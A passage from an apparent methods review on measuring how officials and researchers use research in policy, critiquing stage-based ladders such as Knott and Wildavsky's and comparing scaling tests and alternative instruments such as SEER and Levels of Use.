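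The wish to look good inflates reports from both researchers, who want to show that their work matters, and officials, who want to appear well informed. Dutch health officials had an extra reason in their municipalities' legal duty. Still, many respondents gave unflattering answers. In the Dutch survey, 43 per cent chose the lowest answer when asked whether research had led them to start new activities, and 29 per cent of the Canadian researchers said they rarely or never sent their results to practitioners.

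The Swiss survey offers a more direct check, because Eschen and colleagues asked respondents for evidence of the highest level they claimed. Some of the evidence was good, such as local communities having tested or adopted ways of managing invasive trees that a project had helped to develop. But in many cases, respondents who claimed a higher stage pointed to journal articles, websites, social media posts, or meetings and presentations. Posts and presentations are evidence only of transmission, meaning that someone sent the results out.

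Eschen and colleagues call this overestimation, and note that an earlier review of self-reported adherence to clinical guidelines found something similar. They first suspected that respondents didn't know what had become of their work, but in the interviews people explained its use in some detail, and the team saw no sign of deliberate misrepresentation. Some claims may have been true, with respondents pasting in whatever link was handy. The interviews can't settle this, because the eleven interviewees were members of the project teams and almost all worked at academic institutions. The check does show that a claimed stage and a documented stage can be far apart, even in a programme that did not use such evidence to judge whether projects had succeeded. The temptation to overclaim would have been stronger if funding had depended on the answers.

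### The people who did not reply

About two thirds of the officials the Laval group approached are missing from the results. The usual worry is that people with no interest in research don't reply to a questionnaire about it, which would make use look more common than it is. Use could also look less common than it is if the officials most involved in a policy are too busy to reply.

Extreme assumptions show how far non-response could have distorted the results. If the return was 35 per cent in every policy domain and everyone who didn't reply would have answered "never" throughout, the highest domain mean would fall from 56.62 to about 33, and the lowest from 41.03 to 28. If the researchers' 159 unusable replies are left out and none of the 1,864 researchers who never answered had reached application, the share who did would drop from a third to 13 per cent. If all of them had, it would rise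 to 74 per cent. The true figures are surely much closer to the published ones than to either extreme, but the return rate alone isn't enough to tell how close.

Comparisons between groups are somewhat safer, provided that the same kinds of people fail to respond in each. If environmental officials who ignore research don't return the questionnaire, but education officials who ignore it do, research use among environmental officials will look higher than it is.

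The Dutch survey gives some evidence on who drops out. The researchers had no national list of local health officials, so they asked the 28 regional health services for names, and eight declined to help. The services that agreed may have cared more than the others about having their research used. Of the 339 officials on the resulting list, some declined to take part because they lacked time or interest, and a few mentioned a poor relationship with their regional service. *Looking for interaction* acknowledges that both kinds of selection could make the survey overstate use.

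The researchers probably added to the exaggeration when they later excluded 18 of the 173 officials who completed the questionnaire. These 18 had said they did not know the epidemiological reports. Excluding them made sense for the researchers' purpose, because someone who doesn't know a report can't say whether it was easy to read. But a survey of how deeply research is taken up should count them at or near the bottom of the ladder. Including them with the lowest answer would have reduced the mean for better understanding of the region's health problems from 2.80 to about 2.61.

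### What a review of sixty measures found

Squires and colleagues screened 42,770 titles and found 97 studies that asked people in healthcare about their own use of research. These studies contained 60 measures, only seven of which appeared in more than one study. Nearly all the respondents were nurses or other healthcare providers, and only five studies dealt with decision-makers, so applying the findings to government officials requires some caution. Only two of the 60 measures treated research use as a process with stages, and one of those was the seven-item questionnaire from 2007.

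The reviewers looked first at reliability, or whether a measure gives consistent results. Alpha was above 0.70 in 29 of the 31 studies that reported it, but the reviewers suspected that researchers tend to publish the statistic when it is favorable. Only three studies gave the same people the same questions twice, a week apart, and the answers were stable. None of the three used the ladder, whose 2007 version had an alpha of 0.87 and no repeat test.

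Validity is harder to establish, because it concerns whether the scores mean what their users take them to mean. Squires and colleagues followed professional testing standards that recognise four sources of evidence for validity. For a stages-of-utilization scale, the first would be whether the items cover all of research use, including changes in thinking. The second would be whether respondents understand the items as intended, for instance whether officials take "adoption" to mean a formal vote or their own efforts. The third would be whether the items relate to one another as the theory predicts, and the fourth would be whether scores rise and fall with things that should accompany research use, such as a favourable attitude to research.

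No measure had evidence from all four sources. Six had evidence from three sources, sixteen (including the 2007 ladder) from two, and twenty-six from one, while twelve had none. The reviewers acknowledge that the ranking is rough, because it is based on the number of sources and not the quality of the evidence. Each of the six top-ranked measures had been tested in only one study.

Some faults arose before the questionnaires were tested. Only eight of the 97 studies defined research use in the questionnaire, so most respondents had to supply their own definition. Researchers also altered measures but kept their names, which hid the need to test them again. One nursing questionnaire was used in eight further studies under the same name, with changes to its items and to the practices it covered. The ladder's stages have been changed in a similar way.

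The reviewers also objected to measures that count reading research as using it. Thirteen of the 60 measures assessed things related to use instead of use itself. The reviewers did not include the ladder among these 13, and reading is a legitimate early step on a scale of stages. But when someone adds the stages together, a high total can come mostly from reading and discussion, as with the official who scored 61 without affecting any decision.

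The most serious gap for tracking uptake over time is in responsiveness, a measure's ability to detect real change. Squires and colleagues found no evidence of it for any of the 60 measures. If an agency's mean score rises from 45 to 50 after a training course on evidence, its staff may be using more research, but they may also have learned from the course that they are expected to report using it.

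## Whether each stage depends on the one before

Landry and colleagues treat their ladder as cumulative, as Lester did his index. Their companion article, *Utilization of social science research knowledge in Canada* (2001), defines utilization as a six-stage cumulative process, but that definition is not evidence that people use research in that order.

The cumulative claim combines four premises:

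1. The stages come in a fixed order.
2. Nobody reaches a stage without passing all the earlier ones.
3. Later stages matter more than earlier ones.
4. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on reflect how much more they matter.

Some of these could be true and others false. For example, school years come in a fixed order, but a few children skip one, and nobody thinks the sixth year is worth six times as much as the first.

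### Researchers missing from the count

In the 2001 survey of researchers, the number who passed fell at every stage.

| Stage | Researchers counted | Passed | Pass rate | Share of all 1,229 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 1,229 | 868 | 71% | 71% |
| Cognition | 868 | 800 | 92% | 65% |
| Reference | 800 | 630 | 79% | 51% |
| Effort | 630 | 534 | 85% | 43% |
| Influence | 534 | 460 | 86% | 37% |
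| Application | 460 | 412 | 90% | 34% |

At each stage the team counted only researchers who had passed the stage before, so the numbers could not have risen whatever the researchers had answered. This makes them weaker evidence than they appear to be that each stage depends on the one before. Suppose an anthropologist never sends her results to anyone, but a housing charity finds one of her articles online, cites it and changes its rules because of it. She fails at transmission and is not counted at any later stage, although she could truthfully answer "sometimes" for all of them.

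The published figures don't show how many researchers were in her position. They show that 48 people passed influence but failed at application, and that another 769 had dropped out earlier, but nobody counted those 769 people's answers about application. The number of researchers whose results practitioners at least sometimes applied could therefore be anywhere from 412 (if none of the 769 had such results) to 1,181 (if all of them did). Neither extreme is likely, but Landry and colleagues could have narrowed the range. They calculated the scale's Cronbach's alpha from all 1,229 researchers and all six items, so they evidently had the missing answers.

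The counting method doesn't fix the pass rates in the same way. They rise from 79 per cent at reference to 90 per cent at application, though one might have expected the later stages to be harder to pass. Perhaps the early stages had already filtered out the researchers whose work was least useful to practitioners, or perhaps people who tick "sometimes" once tend to keep ticking it.

### The officials' averages

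The Laval group's 2003 survey of officials is more revealing, because its average for each stage doesn't depend on passing the one before. On the five-point scale, the means were 2.38 for reception, 3.20 for cognition, 1.75 for discussion, 2.33 for reference, 2.15 for adoption (which in this version meant making efforts to favour the use of research) and 2.25 for influence. The averages rise three times from one stage to the next, whereas they could only fall or stay level if every use at one stage required a use at the stage before.

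The largest rise, from reception to cognition, can occur without officials skipping a stage, because the cognition item covers only the research they received. An official who receives two reports a year and reads both can truthfully answer "rarely" for reception and "always" for cognition.

The same explanation doesn't work for the other two rises. An official can cite a study without attending a meeting about it, and research can influence decisions in her unit through a colleague's efforts rather than her own. However, the Laval group had just added the discussion stage. Without it and the cognition item, the means are 2.38, 2.33, 2.15 and 2.25, which is close to a steady fall. "Does not apply" answers scored 0, so they may also have lowered the mean for discussion if many officials had jobs with few meetings.

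Even a steady fall would not have proved the premise, however. Suppose 60 of 100 officials cite research and 40 push for its use. Those 40 might all be among the 60 who cite it, as the ladder requires, but they might instead be the 40 who never cite it. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to compare each official's answers to both questions.

### How to test for an order

Cronbach's alpha can't show whether each stage depends on the one before, because it ignores the order of the stages. The oldest suitable method is Guttman scaling. On a perfect Guttman scale, if you know how many stages someone has passed, you know which ones. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* notes that perfect scales are rare, so researchers usually have to test how close the answers come to one.

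The table below shows hypothetical answers from eight officials. The last column shows the minimum number of answers that would have to change for the pattern to fit the ladder.

| Official | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Answers out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
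| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| F | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| G | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 |
| H | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |

Four of the 48 answers are out of place, so the coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 4/48, or 0.92. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. But this coefficient can be high simply because most people pass the easy stages and fail the hard ones. Guessing the majority answer to each stage for everyone would get 17 of the 48 answers wrong. The coefficient of scalability measures how much better the ladder does than this guess. Here it is 1 − 4/17, or 0.76, and the usual minimum is 0.60. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, with ten people and five questions, gives similar results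 of 0.90 and 0.75.

Three of the eight officials skipped a stage, so inferring their earlier stages from their highest one would be wrong for all three. An analyst who reported only these two coefficients would still conclude that the invented answers fit the order of stages well. A report on a stage scale should therefore give the share of people who fit the order as well as the share of answers that do.

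The analyst also has to fix the order before looking at the data. Guttman scaling often starts by sorting the questions from the most to the least popular. For the Canadian officials, sorting by the means would give the order cognition, reception, reference, influence, adoption and discussion. If their answers fitted this order well, they would support a different ladder from the one the Laval group proposed.

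Mokken and Rasch models allow for some randomness in the answers. *The Chinese version of the Myocardial Infarction Dimensional Assessment Scale (MIDAS)* explains that, in a Mokken scale, people are more likely to endorse easy items before harder ones. The coefficient H measures how well the items scale together, with 0.30 as the usual minimum. Researchers then check separately whether the items keep the same order of difficulty for everyone.

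The two checks can give different results. *Construction of a questionnaire based on the Health Action Process Approach* describes a survey of Dutch parents about brushing their children's teeth. Twenty-seven of its items formed a scale of medium strength (H = 0.45), but the researchers could not put them in one order that held across respondents. *The Slovak Revised Dyadic Adjustment Scale*, which covers a questionnaire for couples, also reports some violations of order but describes them as common and no bar to using the scale. That is reasonable when the aim is a total score for how well a couple get along, but not for a scale of research-use stages, where the order is what the scale is meant to measure.

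The Rasch model is stricter. It gives each person a level θ and each stage a difficulty *b*, and sets the probability of passing at

P(pass) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A person whose level equals the difficulty of a stage has an even chance of passing it. If the model fits, the stages have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and the estimates show how far apart they are. Researchers could then stop assuming that the stages are evenly spaced.

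None of these methods can show that one stage leads to another. More people own a bicycle than a car, and most car owners may also own a bicycle, but nobody needs a bicycle to get a car. To show dependence, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or find out what happens to those who miss a stage.

No Guttman, Mokken or Rasch test of the Knott and Wildavsky ladder appears to have been published. Squires (2011), the lead author of the review of sixty measures, did use item response theory, which includes Mokken and Rasch models, in her doctoral thesis. She applied it to answers from care workers in nursing homes, but her scale measured conceptual use and had no stages.

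### Two ladders that researchers did test

The best evidence that each stage depends on the one before comes from medicine. In *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996), Pathman and colleagues proposed that doctors become aware of a guideline, then agree with it, then decide to adopt it, and then follow it regularly. The researchers sent questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine American states, and about two thirds replied.

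Of the doctors, 98 per cent were aware of the recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, 70 per cent agreed with it, 78 per cent had adopted it and 30 per cent followed it regularly. These totals mean that at least 7 per cent must have adopted it without agreeing; based on their individual answers, 11 per cent did. For this recommendation, 87.9 per cent of doctors fitted the model at every stage, compared with 90.6 per cent for the other recommendation, on a newer whooping cough vaccine.

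Some doctors would fit any order by chance. If the four answers had been just as common but unrelated to one another, about 69 per cent of doctors would have fitted the model for hepatitis B and about 60 per cent for whooping cough. The real figures are well above that, so the order describes most of these doctors. Doctors who don't fit the order may give a vaccine they doubt because their practice has decided to or because parents expect it. On the older versions of the research ladder, they would have reached implementation without passing through reference, the stage at which research changes how someone thinks. Officials who must follow a rule are probably even more likely to skip that stage than doctors who choose to follow advice.

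A scale with more levels did less well. Stone, Usiak and colleagues (2013), in *Creation and validation of the Level of Knowledge Use Survey (LOKUS) instrument*, started from the levels-of-use scale by Gene Hall and colleagues, one of the rival scales the Laval group had rejected. Hall's group had warned that people might not move through the levels in strict order. Stone's team expanded the scale to ten levels, from non-awareness to modifying the research for new purposes, and three of the four experts they consulted agreed that the levels were developmental. The team then surveyed 215 people about three studies of communication aids for people with speech difficulties, and again four months later.

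Some participants received information about one of the studies during the four months between measurements. Of these, 131 had not heard of the study at the start. At the end, 93 still reported that they had not, and 21 had become aware of it, looked into it or prepared to use it. The other 17 were already using it in a modified way, mostly in collaboration with others. None of the 131 was at initial use or routine use, the two levels between preparing to use the study and modifying it.

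Stone and colleagues concluded that people can skip those levels. Their two surveys can't quite show this, because someone could have passed through initial use in the four months between them. Still, routine use takes time, and it seems unlikely that all 17 got through both levels so quickly. People also moved down. In 50 of 645 answers, someone who had known about a study at the first survey said at the second that they had never heard of it. The team attributed most of these to poor memory or careless answers.

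They responded by merging the ten levels into four: non-awareness, awareness, interest and use. A scale with fewer stages is easier to defend as cumulative because there are fewer stages to skip. But this one would not distinguish an official who tried a recommendation once from one who had followed it for years.

### Whether later stages matter more

Whether a later stage matters more than an earlier one depends on whether the research is sound and applies to the case. Suppose a doctor looks up a guideline, sees that it doesn't suit her patient and rightly does something else. *Beyond the threshold*, an article on clinical guidelines, warns that a study measuring only adherence would wrongly count her as not having adopted the guideline. On a stages-of-utilization scale, she would reach cognition and perhaps reference, but would still score below a colleague who followed the guideline without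 checking whether it applied.

If the ladder really were cumulative, the arbitrary weights of 1 to 6 would matter less than they seem to. With pass-or-fail answers, someone who passed four stages would outrank someone who passed three under any set of positive weights. The weights would affect only the gaps between people, whose totals would be 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 or 21. They start to change the ranking when people skip stages, which means that the index relies most heavily on its weights in the cases where the ladder doesn't hold. (With answers from "never" to "always", they can change the ranking even when nobody skips.)

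Researchers can at least ask people what the weights should be. Makkar, Williamson and colleagues (2015), in *Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers' use*, divided research use into smaller actions and scored each by its relative importance to making health policy. They used conjoint analysis, in which people judge made-up combinations of features and the analyst calculates from those judgements how much each feature counts. The weights are still opinions, but readers can see whose opinions they are.

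### What predicted each move up the ladder

If the six stages measured one general willingness to use research, the same factors should predict each stage. Landry and colleagues tested eleven factors separately for each move to the next stage. The table lists the factors with a p-value below 0.10, meaning a result at least as strong would occur less than one time in ten if the factor had no effect.

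| Move to | Factors that predicted success |
|---|---|
| Transmission | Users' receptivity, dissemination efforts, links with users, external funding, quantitative methods, qualitative methods |
| Cognition | Users' receptivity |
| Reference | Users' receptivity, dissemination efforts, number of publications, external funding |
| Effort | Users' receptivity, adapting reports for users, external funding |
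| Influence | Users' receptivity, number of publications |
| Application | Adapting reports for users, and less reliance on university funding |

(The group also marked four other results as significant at the 10 per cent level, although the p-values they printed for them were between 0.127 and 0.153.)

Users' receptivity predicted the first five moves up the scale. Each extra point on the 30-point receptivity index raised the odds of making the move by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the stage. Receptivity had practically no effect on the last move. Dissemination efforts, on which governments had spent a lot of money, helped with transmission and reference but not with any later stage.

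The result for receptivity is weaker than it looks, because researchers rated their own audiences. One of the index's six statements was that their findings had reached users "at just the right moment to be used". A researcher who agrees has already reported transmission, so some of the correlation is built in. Another was that the research took users' needs into account. The index therefore already captured much of the same information as a separate question about focusing on users' needs, which may be why that question predicted nothing. Landry's group nevertheless advised policymakers not to rely on that focus to move research up the ladder.

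Almost nothing predicted the last move, which may also be because there were few failures to explain. Only 378 researchers remained in the calculation by then, and about nine in ten passed. The models predicted more than 80 per cent of cases correctly at every stage, which the group described as very good. But at application the model was right 89 per cent of the time, while guessing that everyone would pass would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The model clearly beat this guess only at transmission, where it was right 88 per cent of the time and the guess about 71 per cent.

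Even so, the factors differed from one move to the next. Pathman and colleagues found the same among doctors, whose personal characteristics and type of practice typically predicted only one or two moves. This is another reason to report the stages separately.

### The objection to straight lines

Some critics think any sequence of stages misrepresents how research reaches policy. In *Critique and complexity* (2013), Brown reviewed 228 studies and objected to models in which knowledge passes through "chains or flows". He thinks these models describe a process without explaining why researchers and policymakers take part in it. He also thinks they don't distinguish individuals from organisations and wider society, or instrumental use from conceptual use.

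His alternative starts with whether policymakers already favour the idea behind the research and whether the researcher has strong ties to them. A trusted adviser with a popular idea mainly has to present it well, while an outsider with an unpopular idea also has to gain access, establish credibility and create some demand for the evidence. On a stages-of-utilization scale, both might get the same score for moving from reception to reference, although the outsider achieved something much harder.

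The survey of researchers gives another reason to doubt that the stages follow a fixed order. Its index of dissemination efforts included meetings with users to plan a project's subject and scope. An official who attends such a meeting can change the research, and perhaps her own mind, before there are any results to receive.

Brown was criticising models that try to explain why research gets used, and he didn't discuss the Knott and Wildavsky ladder. The ladder's defenders can reply that it only describes how far use has got, which is useful to know even without an explanation. This is a good defence of recording each stage separately, with skipped stages and reversals left visible, but it doesn't justify inferring the earlier stages from the highest one, since that assumes the order instead of observing it.

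The defence also fails when someone uses the ladder to decide what to do. Because the largest group of researchers stopped at transmission, Landry and colleagues advised policymakers to prioritise incentives for sending results out, along with measures to make users more receptive. Among researchers who passed transmission, 47 per cent went on to application. If the 361 who failed at transmission did equally well once given an incentive, about 171 more would reach application. But many of them may have kept their results to themselves because practitioners had little use for them, in which case the incentive would mostly produce unread reports. Knott and Wildavsky raised this doubt about dissemination in 1980, and counting where researchers drop out can't resolve it.

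## Kinds of use a ladder cannot rank, and scales built on other dimensions

A stages-of-utilization scale measures depth of use, or how far research has moved from being received to changing practice. It doesn't measure the kind of use. People may use research to settle a decision (instrumental use), to understand an issue (conceptual use) or to justify a choice they made for other reasons (symbolic use). Even if everyone passes through the stages in order, two officials can reach the same stage for different purposes.

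### Where the three kinds fall on the ladder

*Knowledge in process?* compares the kinds of use with the seven stages and finds that instrumental use overlaps the two highest, implementation and impact. Conceptual use overlaps the third stage, reference, which in this version means that research changed how someone thinks. Symbolic use has no obvious place on the ladder.

The mapping probably starts instrumental use too high on the ladder. It should start at adoption, because when a council votes for a recommendation, research has shaped a particular decision, even if the recommended work never begins.

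The mapping of conceptual use is sound, but treating the ladder as a ranking can understate how much such use matters. Suppose a health ministry reads research on diet and comes to see food prices as a partial cause of obesity, while a clinic reads a study on missed appointments and starts sending patients reminders. The ministry is at the third stage and the clinic at the sixth. But the ministry's new view could affect its decisions on taxes, school meals and advertising for years, while the clinic has fixed one small problem.

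Symbolic use can even happen before there are any findings. Suppose a minister commissions a two-year study of a dangerous road junction to put off paying for traffic lights. There are no results to receive yet, so the study hasn't reached even the first stage, but it has already affected policy by delaying the lights.

### A minister who has already decided

Findings that do exist can be just as hard to grade. Suppose a transport minister decides in March to close a rural railway line to save money. In May, her staff find a study recommending that governments replace little-used lines with buses, and she quotes it in parliament. The line closes in the autumn.

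The line would have closed without the study, but to an analyst working from documents, the study's use would look like implementation, the sixth stage of seven. The documents would show that the ministry received the study, the minister cited it to persuade others, the government adopted its recommendation and the transport department carried it out.

So symbolic use can be mistaken for other kinds of use at several stages of the ladder. The Laval surveys would count her speech as reference because it cites research, and Shafer would count it as effort because she is trying to persuade others. It would fail only the older version of reference, which requires that the study changed her thinking, and documents rarely show whether a study did that.

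The dates are the best evidence. If the cabinet paper is from March and the first request for research is from May, the study can't have caused the decision. When the dates are less clear, the analyst has to ask whether the minister would have kept the line open if the study had favoured trains.

### An agency that is right to say no

Suppose a study reports that prisoners who took a gardening course were half as likely to reoffend as those who didn't. One prison service reads it closely and notices that staff picked the best-behaved prisoners for the course. Those prisoners would probably have reoffended less anyway, so the service decides not to offer the course. A second service reads the study and forgets about it. A third overlooks the flaw and introduces the course in all its prisons.

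The first two services are both at cognition, although the first has arguably reached reference. The third is at implementation, so the service that reasoned worst gets the highest grade. The first service's decision not to act on the research is justified non-use, because the evidence had a real weakness. Non-use can also be justified when a finding is sound but doesn't suit the case, as when a doctor departs from a guideline that doesn't fit her patient.

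KTDRR takes two dimensions of use from the evaluation scholar Michael Quinn Patton, one running from non-use to use and the other from misuse to use. A ladder covers only the first. The second would help to expose the third prison service's mistake. But it concerns how people use research they have taken up, so it has no obvious place for the service that rightly declined. An analyst therefore also has to ask whether non-use was justified.

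KTDRR also warns against judging use by what the researchers intended, because people sometimes find effective uses that the researchers never considered. A fourth prison service might reject the gardening course but copy the study's method of tracking former prisoners, and a ladder built around the study's recommendation would not record that use.

Agencies can also refuse research for bad reasons. *Knowledge in process?* lists four things people weigh even when they believe a finding: whether the problem is important enough, how it affects their own interests, whose responsibility it is and which solutions are available. A prison governor might decline a gardening course for a good reason, such as having no land, or for a worse one, such as fearing that newspapers will call him soft.

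To tell these apart, an analyst needs a record of the agency's reasons and someone qualified to judge them. It also helps to check whether the agency applies its objections consistently. If the service that objected to hand-picked prisoners has accepted a boot camp study with the same flaw, its objection was probably a pretext.

### A change of outlook that nobody cites

Over fifteen years, the officials in a housing ministry might stop blaming homelessness mainly on drinking and start blaming it on a shortage of cheap homes. This could happen without any of them reading the research, if they picked up the idea from training courses, newspapers and younger colleagues.

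This is conceptual use, and it may be the most important effect that housing research has had on the ministry. On the 2010 ladder, the officials have reached the reference stage but skipped reception and cognition. On the Laval ladders, they may not have reached any stage, because they neither received nor cited any research.

A better questionnaire would solve only part of the problem. An analyst could document the change by comparing how ministry papers explained homelessness at the start and end of the fifteen years. But rents may also have risen in that time, and the officials may have drawn their own conclusions from that.

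Yanovitzky and Blitz, in *Improving Use of Research Evidence*, object to splitting use from non-use and to researchers imposing their own idea of what counts as use. They prefer a continuum of engagement, from little or none to frequent, deliberate, systematic and critical. They suggest first finding out where people usually get research, how they interpret it and what they use it for. Their approach would give the careful prison service a high grade and might reveal the training courses that influenced the housing officials. However, an agency could engage critically with research for years without changing anything, so a measure of engagement can't replace a measure of results.

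### SEER: extent and type as separate questions

Some questionnaires separate the depth of research use from the kind of use. *Development and validation of SEER (Seeking, Engaging with and Evaluating Research)* (Brennan, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey for people who work on health policy in Australia. Most of SEER is about their capacity to use research, such as their confidence in judging a study, but two sets of questions cover their use of research over the previous six months.

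The questions on extent cover four phases of policy work: setting the agenda, developing the policy, implementing it and evaluating it. For each phase, respondents rate their use of research from 1 (none) to 6 (extensive), or say that the phase doesn't apply. Their score is the highest of the four ratings. So an official who used research extensively to set the agenda and then ignored it gets the same 6 as one who used it extensively throughout.

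The questions on type are four separate yes-or-no items:

- Conceptual use: research helped the respondent understand an issue.
- Instrumental use: it helped them decide on the content or direction of a policy or programme.
- Tactical use: they used it to persuade others.
- Imposed use: they used it to meet their organisation's requirements.

Respondents can answer yes to all four items, and no type of use scores higher than another. The item on imposed use covers civil servants who cite a report because the law requires it, a case the ladder handles badly.

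Tactical use is broader than symbolic use. The railway minister should answer yes to the item on tactical use, but so should an official who found a study convincing and is now using it to persuade her colleagues. Their other answers should differ, because only the official can truthfully claim conceptual use. But they will differ only if the minister admits that the study taught her nothing.

SEER can partly identify justified non-use, because it includes questions on whether people assessed the methods, reliability and relevance of the research they found. The careful prison service would answer yes to these questions and might report no instrumental use. But SEER's questions are about research in general, so the answers can't show which study someone rejected. SEER would probably also miss the change in the housing ministry, because six months is too short.

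Brennan and colleagues tested SEER on 150 people from 12 agencies, 55 per cent of those they invited. Three or four weeks later they invited 105 of them to repeat the survey, and 57 did. For the extent of use, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.65, slightly below the usual minimum of 0.70. The average score was already about 5 out of 6, so there was little room to detect an improvement.

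The items on type were less stable. Brennan's team measured agreement between the two rounds with kappa, which is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if the answers match no more often than chance would predict. Values below 0.60 usually count as poor to fair.

| Type of use | Answered yes in the first round | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 89% | 0.24 |
| Instrumental | 85% | 0.49 |
| Tactical | 84% | 0.15 |
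| Imposed | 47% | 0.43 |

The low kappas are partly a result of so many people answering yes. For conceptual use, 89 per cent said yes in the first round and 93 per cent in the second. With figures that high, about 84 per cent would give the same answer twice by chance. A kappa of 0.24 then means that about 87 per cent actually did so, which sounds much better. (This is an estimate, because the first figure includes people who didn't take part in the second round.)

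That explanation doesn't work for imposed use, because the answers were split almost evenly. By the same calculation, more than a quarter of respondents changed their answer within a month. The team called the evidence for SEER's measures of research use equivocal. The items are useful for describing what people do with research, but one person's yes-or-no answer is weak evidence.

### Different predictors for different phases

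Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, adapted SEER to ask about type and phase together. Between December 2019 and February 2020 they surveyed American state officials who worked on mental health. They received 224 replies from 49 states, a response rate of 34 per cent.

Officials rated how often they had used research in each of the four ways over the past three years, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very frequently). They gave separate ratings for agenda setting, policy development and implementation. The twelve answers varied together strongly (Cronbach's alpha of 0.90).

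Conceptual, instrumental and tactical use were about equally common, each averaging close to 12 on a scale from 3 to 15. Imposed use averaged 8. Use hardly varied between phases, so the averages alone would have given little reason to separate the phases.

The predictors of use did vary. The table below shows how strongly use was associated with three of them, after adjusting for the others and for the official's education, experience and state. "Leadership" means that the agency's leaders valued research and paid to promote its use. "Poor communication" covers unclear reports, irrelevant questions, a lack of usable recommendations and little contact with researchers. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or below.

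| Research use | Leadership | Research skills | Poor communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 0.12 | 0.16* | −0.20* |
| Policy development | 0.28* | 0.04 | −0.18* |
| Implementation | 0.21* | 0.10 | −0.24* |
| Conceptual use | 0.12 | 0.18* | −0.22* |
| Instrumental use | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.22* |
| Tactical use | 0.09 | 0.17* | −0.14 |
| Imposed use | 0.31* | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Officials with better research skills reported using research more in agenda setting, while leadership was associated with research use in the two later phases. This is plausible, because one skilled official can put a subject on the agenda, but turning it into a policy takes money and other people's cooperation.

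The evidence for the difference is weaker than it appears from the asterisks. When Purtle and colleagues applied stricter thresholds to allow for the number of models they had run, only six of the eleven marked results met them, and none of the six concerned skills. The team also compared the sizes of the coefficients across phases without formally testing the differences. The safest conclusion is that leadership mattered once a policy was in development and that officials who complained of poor communication used research less.

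Legal requirements seemed to make no difference to imposed use. Forty-three per cent of respondents worked in states whose laws required research evidence in mental health policymaking. Their average score for imposed use was 7.88, compared with 8.13 elsewhere, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Some officials may not have known about the law, or may not have thought of their work as compliance.

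How common each type appears may depend on how researchers ask about it. Purtle and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of health officials in the Australian state of Victoria, in which 50 per cent reported conceptual use, 45 per cent instrumental use and 19 per cent tactical use. Tactical use was instead the most common of the four types when researchers in Sydney interviewed policymakers about 131 policy documents and scored the answers themselves. The two studies covered different agencies, but officials may also be more willing to describe how they argued for a policy than to tick a box saying they used research to persuade.

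Purtle and colleagues ask whether agencies should prioritize instrumental use, which is closest to a decision, over tactical use, which can promote policies that the evidence doesn't support. They find little guidance in the literature. No survey can settle the question, because the answer depends on what an agency wants from research.

### Scales that start with a practice

The Knott and Wildavsky ladder has only one stage for carrying out a decision. Researchers who study new teaching methods and care programmes have divided this stage much more finely. Their scales track a new practice but don't establish whether research led to it. The table below lists the levels of three of these scales. Levels in the same row aren't equivalent, because each scale describes something different.

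| Levels of Use: one person | Adoption Impact Ladder: an organisation | Stages of Implementation Completion: a site introducing a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Nonuse | 0. No adoption | 1. Engagement |
| 1. Orientation | 1. Awareness | 2. Consideration of feasibility |
| 2. Preparation | 2. Assimilation | 3. Readiness planning |
| 3. Mechanical use | 3. Conversion | 4. Staff hired and trained |
| 4A. Routine | 4. Allocation of funding | 5. Monitoring of adherence in place |
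| 4B. Refinement | 5. Provision of resources | 6. Services and consultation begin |
| 5. Integration | 6. Routinization | 7. Ongoing services, with monitoring and feedback |
| 6. Renewal | | 8. Competency |

### How well one person uses a practice

Gene Hall and his colleagues developed the Levels of Use scale to study change in schools. They needed more than a yes-or-no answer because Hall found three ways of not using a new practice and five ways of using it, according to *Concerns-Based Adoption Model (CBAM)*, a training video from SEDL, the education research organisation that published the scale's manual.

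A teacher at orientation is finding out about a new mathematics curriculum, and one at preparation is getting ready to teach it for the first time. At mechanical use, she can barely plan beyond tomorrow and has to keep checking the manual. SEDL says 60 to 70 per cent of people are at this level in their first year. At routine, she has a settled way of teaching the curriculum and changes little. At refinement, she alters it to help her pupils learn more, and at integration she does this together with colleagues. At renewal, she looks for major changes or a better alternative.

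A trained interviewer assigns the level after asking a branching set of questions, and can also observe the teacher in class. According to Learning Forward (2021), an association for educators' professional development, the short version of the interview is called the One-Legged Interview because the interviewer should be able to finish it before getting tired of standing on one leg. Research interviews take longer.

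The simplified interview questions in Learning Forward's *How well is change progressing in your school or system?* (2024) show why the interviewer's training matters. One question is whether the teacher is making changes to the practice, and if so, what kind. A "no" leads to mechanical use or routine, and a "yes" leads to the higher levels. But the same guide describes mechanical users as making changes to organise their work, so a struggling teacher who truthfully answers "yes" could be placed at refinement unless the interviewer finds out what the changes are for. Learning Forward says its version is for deciding what support people need, not for evaluating them.

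SEDL's *Levels of Use* says researchers have tested the wider model for reliability and validity, but it gives no figures. Hall says the levels follow a logical progression but that interviewers have to look at each one independently, so he doesn't treat them as cumulative.

The scale separates users whom the Knott and Wildavsky ladder groups together. On the ladder, a teacher struggling through her first term and one who has adapted the curriculum over five years have both reached implementation. The scale also gives some credit for doubt, because it places someone looking for a better alternative at the highest level. But a teacher who studies the curriculum and rightly rejects it before using it is rated a nonuser, like colleagues who never looked at it.

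### When a practice becomes routine

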